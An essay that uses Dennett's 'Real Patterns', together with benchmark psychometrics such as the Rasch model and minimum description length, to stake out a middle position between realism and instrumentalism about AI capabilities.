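# Real patterns as a middle position between realism and instrumentalism about AI capabilities

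## What the dispute about AI capabilities is about

A developer reports that its new language model is good at coding, citing a high score on a coding benchmark, a standard set of programming tasks. The report may simply record how many of the tasks the model solved, which a log of the test is enough to support. It may also be a prediction that the model will solve programming tasks it hasn't been given yet. Supporting that prediction requires results on further tasks. Or it may mean that training produced a skill inside the model that causes the good results, in which case the developer needs an argument that the score came from such a skill and not from another kind of cause.

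Realists and instrumentalists about AI capabilities disagree about how much we can rightly claim when we say that a model has a capability. A realist takes coding skill, for example, to be a property of the model that causes its test results, while an instrumentalist takes "coding skill" to be a convenient phrase for summarising and predicting those results. The dispute has some practical importance because regulators rely on capability claims. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) points out that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act refer to benchmarks.

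The terms benchmark, performance, capability and harness are easily confused. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark in *Measuring what Matters* as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric counts exact matches with the right answer. A model's performance is what it did on one such test, while a capability is what it can do across a range of tasks. A harness is the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during the test, and the same model can score quite differently in another harness. Carro and colleagues accordingly include the tools, settings and computing budget when describing what an evaluator has tested.

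*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka 2026) sets out what evaluators need in order to draw progressively stronger conclusions from a benchmark score. A score supports an estimate of the model's expected score on new tasks of the same kind if the test tasks had no influence on the model, are independent draws from one source, and are numerous enough. Extending the conclusion to other benchmarks requires evidence that results stay stable when the tasks change. Extending it to programming in general also requires an argument that the benchmark captures what programming involves. A claim about an underlying capability requires all of this and a theory of what the capability is. The paper's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting images into classes. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images,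 but their ranking stayed the same. The original scores therefore predicted which models would do better, but not how well each would do. Neither result bears directly on what goes on inside the models.

To reason from a test in this way, we need what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the phenomenon that the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues looked for it in 445 benchmarks for language models. Most of the articles (78.2 percent) defined their phenomenon, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity.

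### Ability in a formula

Evaluators who want a number for the capability itself often borrow one from the statistics of examinations. The number is a latent variable: a quantity in a statistical model that nobody observes directly and that the analyst estimates from results that people do observe. Item response theory is a family of such models. Its simplest member, the Rasch model of 1960, gives each test taker one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and makes the chance of a pass depend only on ability minus difficulty:

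$$P(\text{model } m \text{ passes task } i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$ and $b_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$. When the two are equal, the model has a 50 percent chance of passing. The chance is about 73 percent when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88 percent when it is two units above. The analyst chooses the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table of passes and failures most probable. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty.

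*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) gives a coding example that assigns difficulties to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, has a difficulty of −0.75, and SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, has a difficulty of 0.95. Under the formula, a model with an ability of 0.95 should score 50 percent on SWE-bench and about 85 percent on HumanEval.

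If a single number describes each model's ability, the abler model must have the better chance on every task, but real results don't always fit this. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by seven correct answers in total, so the Rasch model would give them almost the same chance on each question. But OpenBuddy did better on the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logical deductions about three objects. Luo and colleagues therefore add a term to the formula for how well a given model and question suit each other.

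The algebra is the same whether $\theta$ stands for something in the model that produces passes or is a convenient number that an analyst calculates from those passes.

### Realism, component realism and instrumentalism

For a realist, a model has or lacks coding skill before anyone tests it, even if nobody has a word for the skill. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, describes capability-oriented evaluation in this spirit, as measuring latent factors in a system that cause differences in test performance. In his maze example, the share of mazes a system solves will fall if the tester adds harder ones, even though the system has not changed. The size of the largest maze it can reliably solve should stay the same, which makes that size a better candidate for a fact about the system.

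The strongest argument for realism is that measurements can be wrong. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) imagine that John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test. Under the theory behind the test, Jane may still be more intelligent, and the probability of such a mistake can be calculated. But the test can only rank them wrongly if there is a true order. AI evaluators also talk about measurement error in this way. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 percent of benchmarks require an output format that can be hard for models to produce. An evaluator who complains that the format concealed a model's reasoning ability assumes that the model had that ability. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* concludes more generally that it is incoherent to say a procedure distorts a measurement unless the attribute being measured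 exists independently of the procedure.

An instrumentalist can restate some claims about ability as predictions about results. "The format concealed the ability" might mean only that the model would score higher in another format. This restatement is fair, but it gives no reason to treat the higher score as the better guide to what the model can do.

Scores can't establish everything that realists claim. Borsboom and colleagues, who are realists themselves, report that if people toss coins and an analyst treats the outcomes as answers to test questions, the results fit the Rasch model perfectly. They also note that a theory of five continuous personality traits and a theory of six personality types can imply the same averages and correlations in the data, so a good fit leaves open even whether people differ in degree or in kind. The coin case may be less damaging to realism than it looks,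 because everybody has the same chance on each toss, and any apparent difference in "ability" between two people would vanish in the next round. A realist can reasonably ask for repeated success as well as fit. But repeated success only adds more results, and the realist's claim is about what causes them.

Component realism is a stricter view, on which coding skill is real only if some discrete part or state inside the model corresponds to it. Its appeal is that equal scores can come from different internal workings, and those workings determine performance on unfamiliar tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Her group tested OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles each based on one simple concept, and asked for the rule as well as the finished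 grid. When the models got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. A stated rule is only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, so these figures support only tentative conclusions. Mitchell wants evaluators to be curious about mechanisms, but a component realist also requires a separate part or state for each capability.

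That demand is hard to justify from test scores. Borsboom and colleagues concluded that a latent variable may cause differences between test takers while having no causal role within any one of them. If the same holds for AI, coding skill could account for differences between models without being a component of any model. Borsboom (2015) reports in *What is causal about individual differences?* that Weinberger rejects this conclusion and holds that any latent variable that is a cause must be a cause within the individual. Whichever of them is right, a table that compares many models at one time does not describe the process inside a single model, and Borsboom and colleagues insist that conclusions about individuals require data on the process within the individual and a model of it. The component realist also faces a problem if researchers search a model and find no discrete component that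 corresponds to coding, because the view then requires denying that the model has a skill whose results people may be relying on every day.

Instrumentalists avoid these burdens by claiming less. On their view, "coding skill" summarizes thousands of passes and failures and helps a buyer choose a model, but there is no further fact about whether the skill is really there. *Latent variables*, a chapter of Borsboom's *Measuring the Mind* (2005), opens with a warning from the psychologist B. F. Skinner that trouble begins once one has turned the adjective "able" into the noun "ability". The view also fits how people construct scores. According to *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, psychologists set the average IQ at 100 by convention and compare each person with an age group, so two people with the same test performance may receive different IQs. Model rankings can depend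 on similar choices. Two of the models that Luo and colleagues studied had totals that differed by 14 answers out of 5,761. Some of their success was related to which option was correct, such as "Yes" or "No". When the analysts left the estimated contribution of this relationship out of the scores, the two models moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. An instrumentalist could conclude that which model is "better" depends on the analyst's purpose.

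Instrumentalism makes it hard to explain why predictions succeed. If the name of a capability refers to nothing beyond past results, it is unclear why it should fit results that did not exist when the name was coined. Borsboom and colleagues repeat this old objection and add that an instrumentalist has no principled reason to weight the test questions one way rather than another. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) proposes a method that raises the same difficulty, in which different models get different questions but are all placed on one scale of ability. Operationalists, who are close to instrumentalists, hold that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure that measures it. For them the common scale makes no sense, because different questions would measure different things. An instrumentalist can accept the scale because it predicts well, but still has to explain why it does.

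The realist's answer to the puzzle is that the model did well on both the old tasks and the new ones because it has the skill. This is close to repeating the observation until somebody says what the skill consists of.

### How evaluators use the words

Writers on AI evaluation use both realist and instrumentalist language, sometimes for the same symbol. Luo and colleagues call $\theta$ "overall model performance", which commits them to little more than the results. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) also uses the Rasch formula but calls $\theta$ the model's "latent ability". *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) goes further and derives from stated assumptions that the Rasch model is "the data-generating model", and therefore that results on any two questions should correlate positively. It concludes that any question breaking this pattern is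 probably faulty. This argument infers results from ability, as a realist would. An instrumentalist could apply the same filter, but would have less reason to blame the question when its results don't fit the formula.

Wording alone is weak evidence of what researchers believe, since they may have borrowed a term like "latent ability" along with the formula. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that psychologists tend to suppose that a trait causes the test results, whereas makers of AI benchmarks mostly define what they are measuring by choosing tasks ad hoc.

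Some researchers use both senses in one argument. Burden defines capabilities as causes of performance, but he also holds that evaluation is for prediction and wants evaluators to prioritize a construct's power to predict future scores. Mitchell writes that benchmark performance rarely predicts a model's "actual capabilities in the real world", which treats the capability as something separate from the score. A few lines later, she counts a benchmark as valid to the extent that performance on it predicts the more general ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka deliberately separate the two senses. They treat whether an attribute causes the scores as a question of ontology, and ask only which inferences from the scores an evaluator can justify.

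Disclaimers do not settle the matter either. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes researchers who apply words such as "thought" and "deception" to language models "without implying human-like neural mechanisms". That rules out one kind of inner cause but leaves open whether the words name a real property of another kind or no property at all. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2026) find that the field's assumptions about intelligence are also largely implicit. They compare the disagreement to the long quarrel over whether *g*, the general factor in human intelligence tests, is a real capacity or a useful statistical artifact. Their "realists" also believe that intelligence is a single universal capacity, which a realist about coding skill does not have to believe.

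A third position, named after the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns", is that a capability is real when a description that attributes it to a system compresses and predicts the system's behaviour better than rival descriptions do. On this view, whether some internal part of the system corresponds to the capability is a separate question.

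## Dennett's account of when a pattern is real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) is about beliefs, not AI capabilities. He began by asking whether people really have beliefs or whether brain science will show that beliefs don't exist. He complained that most philosophers think beliefs must turn out to be either as real as viruses or as imaginary as banshees. He wanted a position in between, and he wanted to show that it didn't just dodge the question.

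Dennett had already defended such a position for years. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasted two views of belief. On the first, asking whether somebody has a belief is like asking whether he has a virus, which is an internal matter of fact that outsiders can guess at. On the second, it is like asking whether he has style or talent, and we tend to answer that it depends on what you're interested in. Dennett accepted part of each view. He held that belief is perfectly objective, but that we can detect it only by using a certain strategy for predicting behaviour and confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy works. Talent is a kind of capability, so his question extends easily to coding skill, although he doesn't extend it himself.

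Dennett calls the strategy the intentional stance. We adopt it by treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on them. Someone playing against a chess computer can use it to predict that the computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. We can also predict what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics, which is the physical stance, or by assuming it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is the design stance. Almost anyone can tell from the design stance when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we need the physical stance to predict what it will do.

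### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett had also compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and philosophers objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful simplifications but strictly false, because the Earth and the Moon are not two points that attract each other. Fred Dretske thought they were perfectly real, because the combined force does act through a point.

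Dennett replies that a centre of gravity is an abstract object, and that we can ask two questions about whether abstract objects are real. The first is whether they exist at all, and the answer is the same for all of them. He illustrates this with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost, which is as well defined as any centre of gravity but useless. The second question, which scientists ask, is which abstract objects deserve to be taken seriously. Centres of gravity do because, unlike the sock centre, they help us to represent real forces. Dennett asks only whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity, and leaves open whether abstract objects exist at all.

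An instrumentalist could agree with everything so far, since he too can say that one point is useful and the other useless. Dennett needs to explain the usefulness by something in the world, not just by our interests. His explanation is that prediction can succeed only where there is some order to exploit. If everything people did were random, no description of them would help us predict what they would do next.

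### Six frames of dots

To explain what this order consists of, Dennett prints six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six. In every row it printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, making five black squares separated by white gaps. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. The program also added random noise in varying amounts. The squares are almost perfect in D, A and C have 25 percent noise, and F has so much that nobody can see any squares.

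Dennett resists saying that the bar code is hidden in F too, even though we know how F came about. He thinks "indiscernible pattern" rightly sounds like a contradiction, because a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised. The history of the data therefore doesn't settle which patterns are in them. For AI, this would mean that a model doesn't have coding skill merely because its developer trained it on code.

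Dennett makes recognisability exact by asking how many bits it takes to send a frame. One can always send a bit map, which lists the dots one by one and takes 900 bits for any frame. A much shorter message for frame D states the bar-code pattern and then lists the exceptions, beginning with dots 57 and 88. A noisier frame has more exceptions and needs a longer message. For frame F, the message is on average slightly longer than the bit map, because the sender uses bits to state a pattern and then cancels it with exceptions. Dennett takes the underlying idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if the shortest program for producing it is about as long as the series itself.

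Dennett concludes that a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The last clause makes this a kind of realism. If somebody split the 900 bits of frame B into groups of four and wrote each group as one digit in base sixteen, we would probably take the result for random digits, because groups of four don't line up with stripes of ten, but the short description would still exist. Similarly, expert chess players can recall a whole position from a real game after a glance and do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while novices find both boards equally hard. People's eyes, training and interests affect which patterns they notice, but not whether a shorter description exists.

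The criterion counts more patterns as real than Dennett's remarks about F suggest. He notes in a footnote that computers produce their "random" digits with short programs, so the digits aren't random in Chaitin's sense. The program that printed F may therefore be a short description of F, in which case the frame contains a real pattern that no one could find by looking at it. His verdict that no description of F is shorter than its bit map holds only for descriptions that list the exceptions one by one.

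In another footnote, Dennett considers an apparent way to cheat. If sender and receiver both have the six frames, the sender can just say "F", which is far shorter than 900 bits. Dennett answers that a system of description has to be general, with a name for every frame that anyone might want to send. There are $2^{900}$ possible frames of 900 dots and $2^n$ names of $n$ bits, so giving each frame its own name takes 900 bits, as many as the bit map. "F" is short only because someone has already sent the receiver the frame it stands for. A word coined for one model's exact record on one test would save nothing for the same reason.

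How much detail a description should keep depends on its purpose. If we want an exact copy of frame A, we have to say "bar code" and list every exception. If we care how much noise there is but not where it falls, "bar code with 25 percent noise" is enough, and A and C count as the same pattern. For other purposes, we can ignore the noise and just say "bar code". Dennett counts all three as descriptions of a real pattern. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse has since proposed a more demanding criterion. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* explains that, under this criterion, a pattern becomes less likely to be real as the interpretation it requires gets more complex.

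### Jones and Brown place their bets

Compression concerns data we already have, but Dennett also considers prediction, because he treats a frame as a window on a much larger world of further data. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as bar code, and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones regards as noise. His pattern is more complicated, but it lets him predict some of the exceptions, so he expects to be wrong only 5 percent of the time.

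Brown claims that his own pattern is more real than Jones's, which he calls a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. He says he is getting just as rich as Brown because his pattern is so easy to use that he can place more bets at good odds.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose Jones is wrong a quarter of the time and bets one dollar at even odds on each of 100 dots. He can expect to win 75 dollars and lose 25, a profit of 50. Brown is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but each bet takes him so much calculation that he can place only 50 in the same time. He can expect a profit of 45 dollars. Brown would do better than Jones if his calculations were quicker or mistakes cost more.

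Dennett thinks we make this trade-off all the time, mostly without choosing to, because evolution and culture have built it into our senses and concepts. Engineers make it when they use Newton's mechanics for most purposes although Einstein's is more accurate, and economists make it when they treat people in markets as perfectly rational although they aren't. So a description can pick out a real pattern even if a more accurate description of the same data exists. Dennett is right that Jones's profits would be inexplicable if there were no pattern for him to exploit. But we can't tell from the profits which of the two patterns to use, and Dennett thinks this can be a practical question that no further fact settles.

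### The Game of Life

Dennett uses the Game of Life as a halfway case between the dots in a frame, which never change, and people, who act. The mathematician John Conway introduced the game in 1970. It is a grid of square cells, each either on or off, that changes in steps. Under its single rule, what happens to a cell depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off.

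If three cells in a horizontal row are on and every cell around them is off, the row becomes a column at the next step and a row again at the step after. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they come on. Other groups of cells travel, such as the glider, a group of five that has the same shape again after four steps but lies one cell further along a diagonal. An eater is a group that can destroy a glider in four steps and then regain its own shape.

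If we describe the grid cell by cell, we can predict every future state with certainty, but only by working through every step. Nothing moves at this level, because each cell stays where it is. If we describe the grid in terms of gliders and eaters instead, we have objects that move and last, and we can often see at once that a glider will run into an eater and disappear. But these predictions need qualifiers such as "usually" or "provided nothing gets in the way", because stray cells left over from earlier events can break a glider up.

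People can also design machines built from gliders and eaters. Mathematicians had proved by 1991 that one of these machines could be a universal Turing machine, a device that can run any computer program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata*, Paul Rendell later built a Turing machine in Life. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing version would need about ten trillion cells. At a millimetre per cell, it would fill a screen three kilometres across and look like a hazy glow to anyone far enough away to see all of it.

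Dennett supposes that such a machine is running a chess program that plays against itself. Someone who knows only about cells would have to calculate trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict what happens next. Someone who realises that the configuration is a Turing machine can work with its symbols and states instead. Someone who realises that it is playing chess can work out White's best move and predict the stream of gliders that stands for it. This last method saves an enormous amount of work, but it can fail if debris breaks the machine before the game ends or if the program plays badly and chooses a different move.

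A shortcut of this kind could usually work on chess-playing configurations, even though no general method can tell us for every starting configuration of Life whether it will eventually die out. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this limit exists because Life can contain a universal computer. The same entry describes a simpler, one-dimensional grid that James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell studied, where the task is to turn all the cells white if most were white at the start, and black if most were black. No rule can do this for every starting row, so researchers judge a rule by how often it succeeds. With the rule that Crutchfield and Mitchell found, we can predict the outcome from how the boundaries between uniform regions meet and combine, without simulating individual cells. Crutchfield's methods also find those regions by a fixed mathematical procedure.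 This supports Dennett's view that higher-level patterns don't depend on a human observer, although the entry itself says that Life's gliders and eaters are in an important sense "in the eye of the beholder".

Dennett says that the intentional stance saves us just as much work with people. If you throw a brick at somebody, you can easily predict that he will duck, but nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles. The prediction would also still hold if many of those details were different. In a passage of *True Believers* reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett describes patterns in human affairs that persist despite physical variations that "might as well be considered random".

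Some readers of a draft took Dennett to mean that beliefs don't cause anything. He replies in a footnote that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. His example is a restaurant window sign that reads "Free Lunch". It would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by in New York would come to believe that lunch was free, and the sign's meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour does. The example is convincing because we could change the sign's wording and see whether the crowd changed. Prediction alone would not establish a causal power, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one.

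### Five views of belief

Dennett compares his view of belief with those of four other philosophers. He says all five agree that talk of beliefs and desires is a very reliable way to predict behaviour, but disagree about why.

Jerry Fodor makes the strongest claim, that beliefs are real only if the pattern we find in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett calls this "industrial-strength" realism, and component realism is the corresponding view of AI capabilities. Dennett answers with another set of frames. This time the program scatters black dots thickly around five centres, leaving no sharp edges. Then it repeatedly picks three dots in a vertical line at random and gives them all whichever colour most of them have. Fairly sharp squares gradually emerge, although no step draws a square. A careful observer can distinguish these frames from the first set, because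 more of the edges are a dot out of place. But Dennett thinks it can still be rational to ignore the difference and describe both sets as bar code.

Donald Davidson is a "regular strength" realist. He accepts that we can interpret the same person's beliefs in more than one way, but compares this to giving a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the two numbers describe the same fact. Dennett calls his own view "mild realism". Like Davidson, he thinks that when we attribute beliefs we are indirectly measuring how a person's brain and body dispose them to behave, and that beliefs are real enough if these measurements predict well. Unlike Davidson, he thinks two interpretations could predict different actions and both do well in the long run, with nothing to make one of them the true one.

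On Richard Rorty's view, as Dennett presents it, the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Dennett suggests that Rorty might attribute the apparent success of belief talk to its users encouraging one another. An instrumentalist about AI capabilities needn't go that far, and can accept that "coding skill" predicts results. Dennett objects that Rorty's explanation could not distinguish belief talk from astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere. He notes that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns, but never by betting on them. He adds that sailors off the coast of Maine do better with an up-to-date chart than with a road map of Kansas, and that the obvious explanation is that the chart shows where the rocks are.

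Paul Churchland denies that there are beliefs. He is impressed by how well belief talk predicts behavior, but he expects neuroscience to discover a pattern so much better that we will give up the old one, except perhaps in everyday life. Dennett grants that a sufficiently detailed description of the brain would predict much of what the intentional stance leaves as noise. But the most detailed description would be a bit map of the brain, which nobody could use. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that neuroscience will find a pattern that is more valuable overall.

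### What Dennett claims to have shown

Dennett argues that his mild realism about beliefs is "quite possibly right" because a parallel view is demonstrably right in simpler cases, but he says he is not trying to prove it. He also claims to have shown that Fodor's and Churchland's views go far beyond the evidence, but not to have refuted them. He leaves the question of whether his own view is a sort of realism or a sort of instrumentalism to anyone who still finds the labels helpful. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) told his critics that he was shy about drawing ultimate conclusions about reality, although he noted that John Haugeland read him as contributing to the theory of what exists.

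This modesty is justified, because the simpler cases are better defined than belief, the case Dennett cares about. We know what the data in a frame are and how many bits it takes to list them. Neither is known for a person, and Dennett never says what would correspond to the dots or how long a description in terms of beliefs would be. His argument about beliefs therefore rests on predictive success, and compression is mostly an analogy. AI capabilities may suit his criterion better in this respect. The results of many models on many tasks form a grid of passes and failures, which an evaluator can list at one bit per entry, as Dennett does with the dots in a frame.

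## What a description must achieve to count as a real pattern

To apply Dennett's criterion, we need a way to count the bits in a description. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses a measure from statistics called total description length:

$$L(\text{pattern})+L(\text{data given pattern})$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the pattern, and the second is the number needed to recover the exact data from the pattern. A more detailed pattern takes more bits to state but leaves fewer exceptions. Statisticians who follow the minimum description length principle choose the description with the smallest sum.

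### What the exceptions cost

Suppose that a share $p$ of the 900 dots in a frame departs from bar code. We could list the exceptions by dot number, as Dennett does with dots 57 and 88. A number up to 900 takes ten bits, so nine exceptions would take 90 bits. But at $p = 0.1$, the 90 exceptions would take 900 bits, as many as the bit map, so listing them would save nothing.

A better method is to number all the possible sets of exceptions in advance and send only the number of the right set. There are fewer than $2^{422}$ ways to choose 90 dots out of 900, so 422 bits are enough. In general the exceptions cost about $900 \times H(p)$ bits, where

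$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain we are about a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The table assumes that it takes 50 bits to state bar code and the number of exceptions.

| Share of wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the pattern | Saving against the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
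| 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | −50 |

Dennett was right to count bar code as a real pattern in the frames with 25 percent noise, only if the sender has an efficient code for the exceptions, because listing them by dot number would take more than 2,000 bits.

With these figures, the bar code pattern stops saving bits when about 36 percent of the dots are wrong. If the stripes covered 9,000 dots, the pattern would still take about 50 bits to state, but it would save bits until about 46 percent were wrong. A faint pattern can therefore be real in a large body of data even if it isn't real in a small part of it.

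*Real patterns and indispensability* (Suñé and Martínez 2021) reports a theorem that requiring every description to consist of a pattern and a list of exceptions lengthens the best description by at most a constant. "Bar code with 90 exceptions" describes a large set of frames, and the other 422 bits specify one of them.

### How far the coding language matters

The 50-bit figure depends on the language in which we state the pattern. In an awkward language, bar code might take 200 bits. A frame with 25 percent noise would then need 930 bits, and bar code would no longer count as real in that frame.

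The choice of language matters much less when there are more data. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, however long the data are, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. In the example, the awkward language adds 150 bits whether we describe one frame or a thousand. Ten frames with 25 percent noise would take about 7,350 bits in the first language and 7,500 in the second, both far below the 9,000 bits of the bit map.

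Someone could still repeat the trick with the name "F" by building the frame into the language. Suñé and Martínez mention the usual remedy of using a language that a very small universal computer can run, so there is no room to hide data in it. We should also choose the language before seeing the data. Even then, if a pattern saves fewer bits than a reasonable change of language would add, the bit count doesn't settle whether the pattern is real.

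### From compression to prediction

The same calculation connects compression with prediction. Suppose we give each dot a 90 percent chance of matching bar code. We can then use short codes for what we expect and long codes for surprises. The ideal code length for an outcome with probability $q$ is $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, so a dot that matches takes 0.15 bits and a dot that doesn't takes 3.32. (Fractions of a bit are possible because one code can cover a long series of dots.) If one dot in ten is wrong, the average is 0.47 bits per dot, or 422 bits for the frame, which is what we needed for the exceptions before. The general reason, which Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give in *Why We Care About Understanding*, is that we don't have to store separately what we can predict. They also report the converse, that any compressor can serve as a predictor.

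Gładziejewski also links description length to Bayesian inference. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a pattern given the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data given the pattern. If we convert each probability into a length with the formula above, the pattern with the shortest total description is the most probable.

Patterns that fit old data by luck are easy to find, but they fail on new data. If we try a million patterns on a frame of coin tosses, the best may save about 20 bits on the exceptions by luck. But stating which of the million we chose also takes about 20 bits, so the total is no shorter. If we didn't count the bits needed to state the pattern, we could make any description count as perfect by adding clauses until no exceptions were left.

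A description that takes few bits can still predict badly if the source of the data changes. Suppose the printer switches from stripes ten dots wide to stripes nine dots wide after the first frame. Bar code is still the best description of that frame, but it will predict the next one badly. We can only find this out from further data, so compression and successful prediction are separate requirements, although the same pattern usually meets both.

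We also have to say which data a pattern is in. Queloz and Beckmann point out that Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations into three laws of planetary motion, but that a stenographer could also have compressed Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating its recurring words. The stenographer's shorthand exploits a real pattern in the catalogue's wording and would probably shorten the next volume too, but it wouldn't help anyone find Mars in the sky.

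### Beating the bit map and beating every rival

Dennett counts any description that improves on the bit map as a description of a real pattern. It is much harder to improve on every other description as well. Gładziejewski gives an example that brings out the difference. He compares three descriptions of the series 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets 10 digits wrong, for a total of 12. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets 2 wrong, for a total of 10. Writing out the series takes 16. (He leaves out the cost of the instruction to repeat, and charges only one bit per error, which is too little to say where the errors are.)

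The second description is the shortest of the three, but a fourth is possible. The series is "01101110" written twice, and describing it that way takes 8 bits, counted as before, with no errors. The first two descriptions both beat the bit map, but neither beats the fourth.

We can show that a pattern beats the bit map by producing one shorter description, but to show that it beats every rival, we would have to know that nobody will ever find a better one. No general method can establish this, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. In practice, saying that a pattern beats every rival can only mean that it beats every rival anyone has tried.

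James Ladyman and Don Ross adopted the more demanding standard in their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They define a real pattern by two conditions, which Suñé and Martínez explain. The first is that the pattern must be projectible. One thing projects another if we can calculate the second from the first, as we can calculate where a planet will be from where it is now. A projectible pattern lets us make such calculations for many unobserved cases. Ladyman and Ross added this requirement to exclude a machine that stores only one answer for one input.

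The second condition is usually called indispensability. It requires that the pattern carry information about some data in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map, and that no physically possible device can project the same data from another real pattern of lower logical depth. The logical depth of a string is the number of steps a computer needs to produce it from its shortest program, so it measures computation rather than program length. For example, a short program can produce the first million digits of pi but needs many steps to do so, whereas the shortest program for a million coin tosses is about as long as the list and only has to print it. Suñé and Martínez consider depth an unusual choice and use length instead, as do most philosophers who write about real patterns.

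Suñé and Martínez show that Ladyman and Ross's definition doesn't exclude redundant patterns, although it was meant to. They imagine joining three random blocks of 200 megabytes each into a 600-megabyte string, then writing that string twice to make a dataset of 1,200 megabytes. The first block is clearly a pattern, because it occurs twice, and having it shortens the program for the whole dataset from about 600 megabytes to about 400. They then add 200 megabytes of junk to the end of the first block. The longer string shortens the program by just as much, so it carries information about the data. It would be redundant only if something shorter could project the entire dataset, and nothing under 600 megabytes can do that. So the block with the junk counts as real, and so does any informative string that is shorter than the shortest program for the data.

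Their repair is to compare what patterns contribute. Write $K(D\mid P)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces the data $D$ when it can use the pattern $P$. A pattern $Q$ is dispensable if there is another pattern $P$ such that

$$K(D\mid P,Q)=K(D\mid P)\quad\text{and}\quad K(P)<K(Q)$$

This means $Q$ adds nothing to what we get from $P$, and $P$ is simpler. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset and is indispensable for that dataset. The block with the junk fails this test because the plain block carries the same information without it. The plain block passes even though the 600-megabyte string contains it, since that string is longer.

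In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) thinks Ladyman and Ross's second condition leaves at most one real pattern in any dataset, and he objects that they give no reason to expect only one. Suñé and Martínez think it leaves far too many. Their reading follows the definition more closely, because a pattern must reproduce all the data to project them, and few patterns can. The repaired condition avoids both objections. It allows several patterns in the same data, as long as each contributes something that no simpler pattern does. Jones's bar code and Brown's more accurate pattern can both be real, because Brown's predicts more and Jones's is simpler.

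A description, then, is better understood as beating every rival if it contributes something the simpler ones leave out, even if it isn't the one best description. Scientists rarely ask for the one best description. Suñé and Martínez mention CpG islands, stretches of DNA with a high concentration of a certain pair of bases. Biologists treat them as an important pattern, although nobody could reconstruct a genome from their locations alone.

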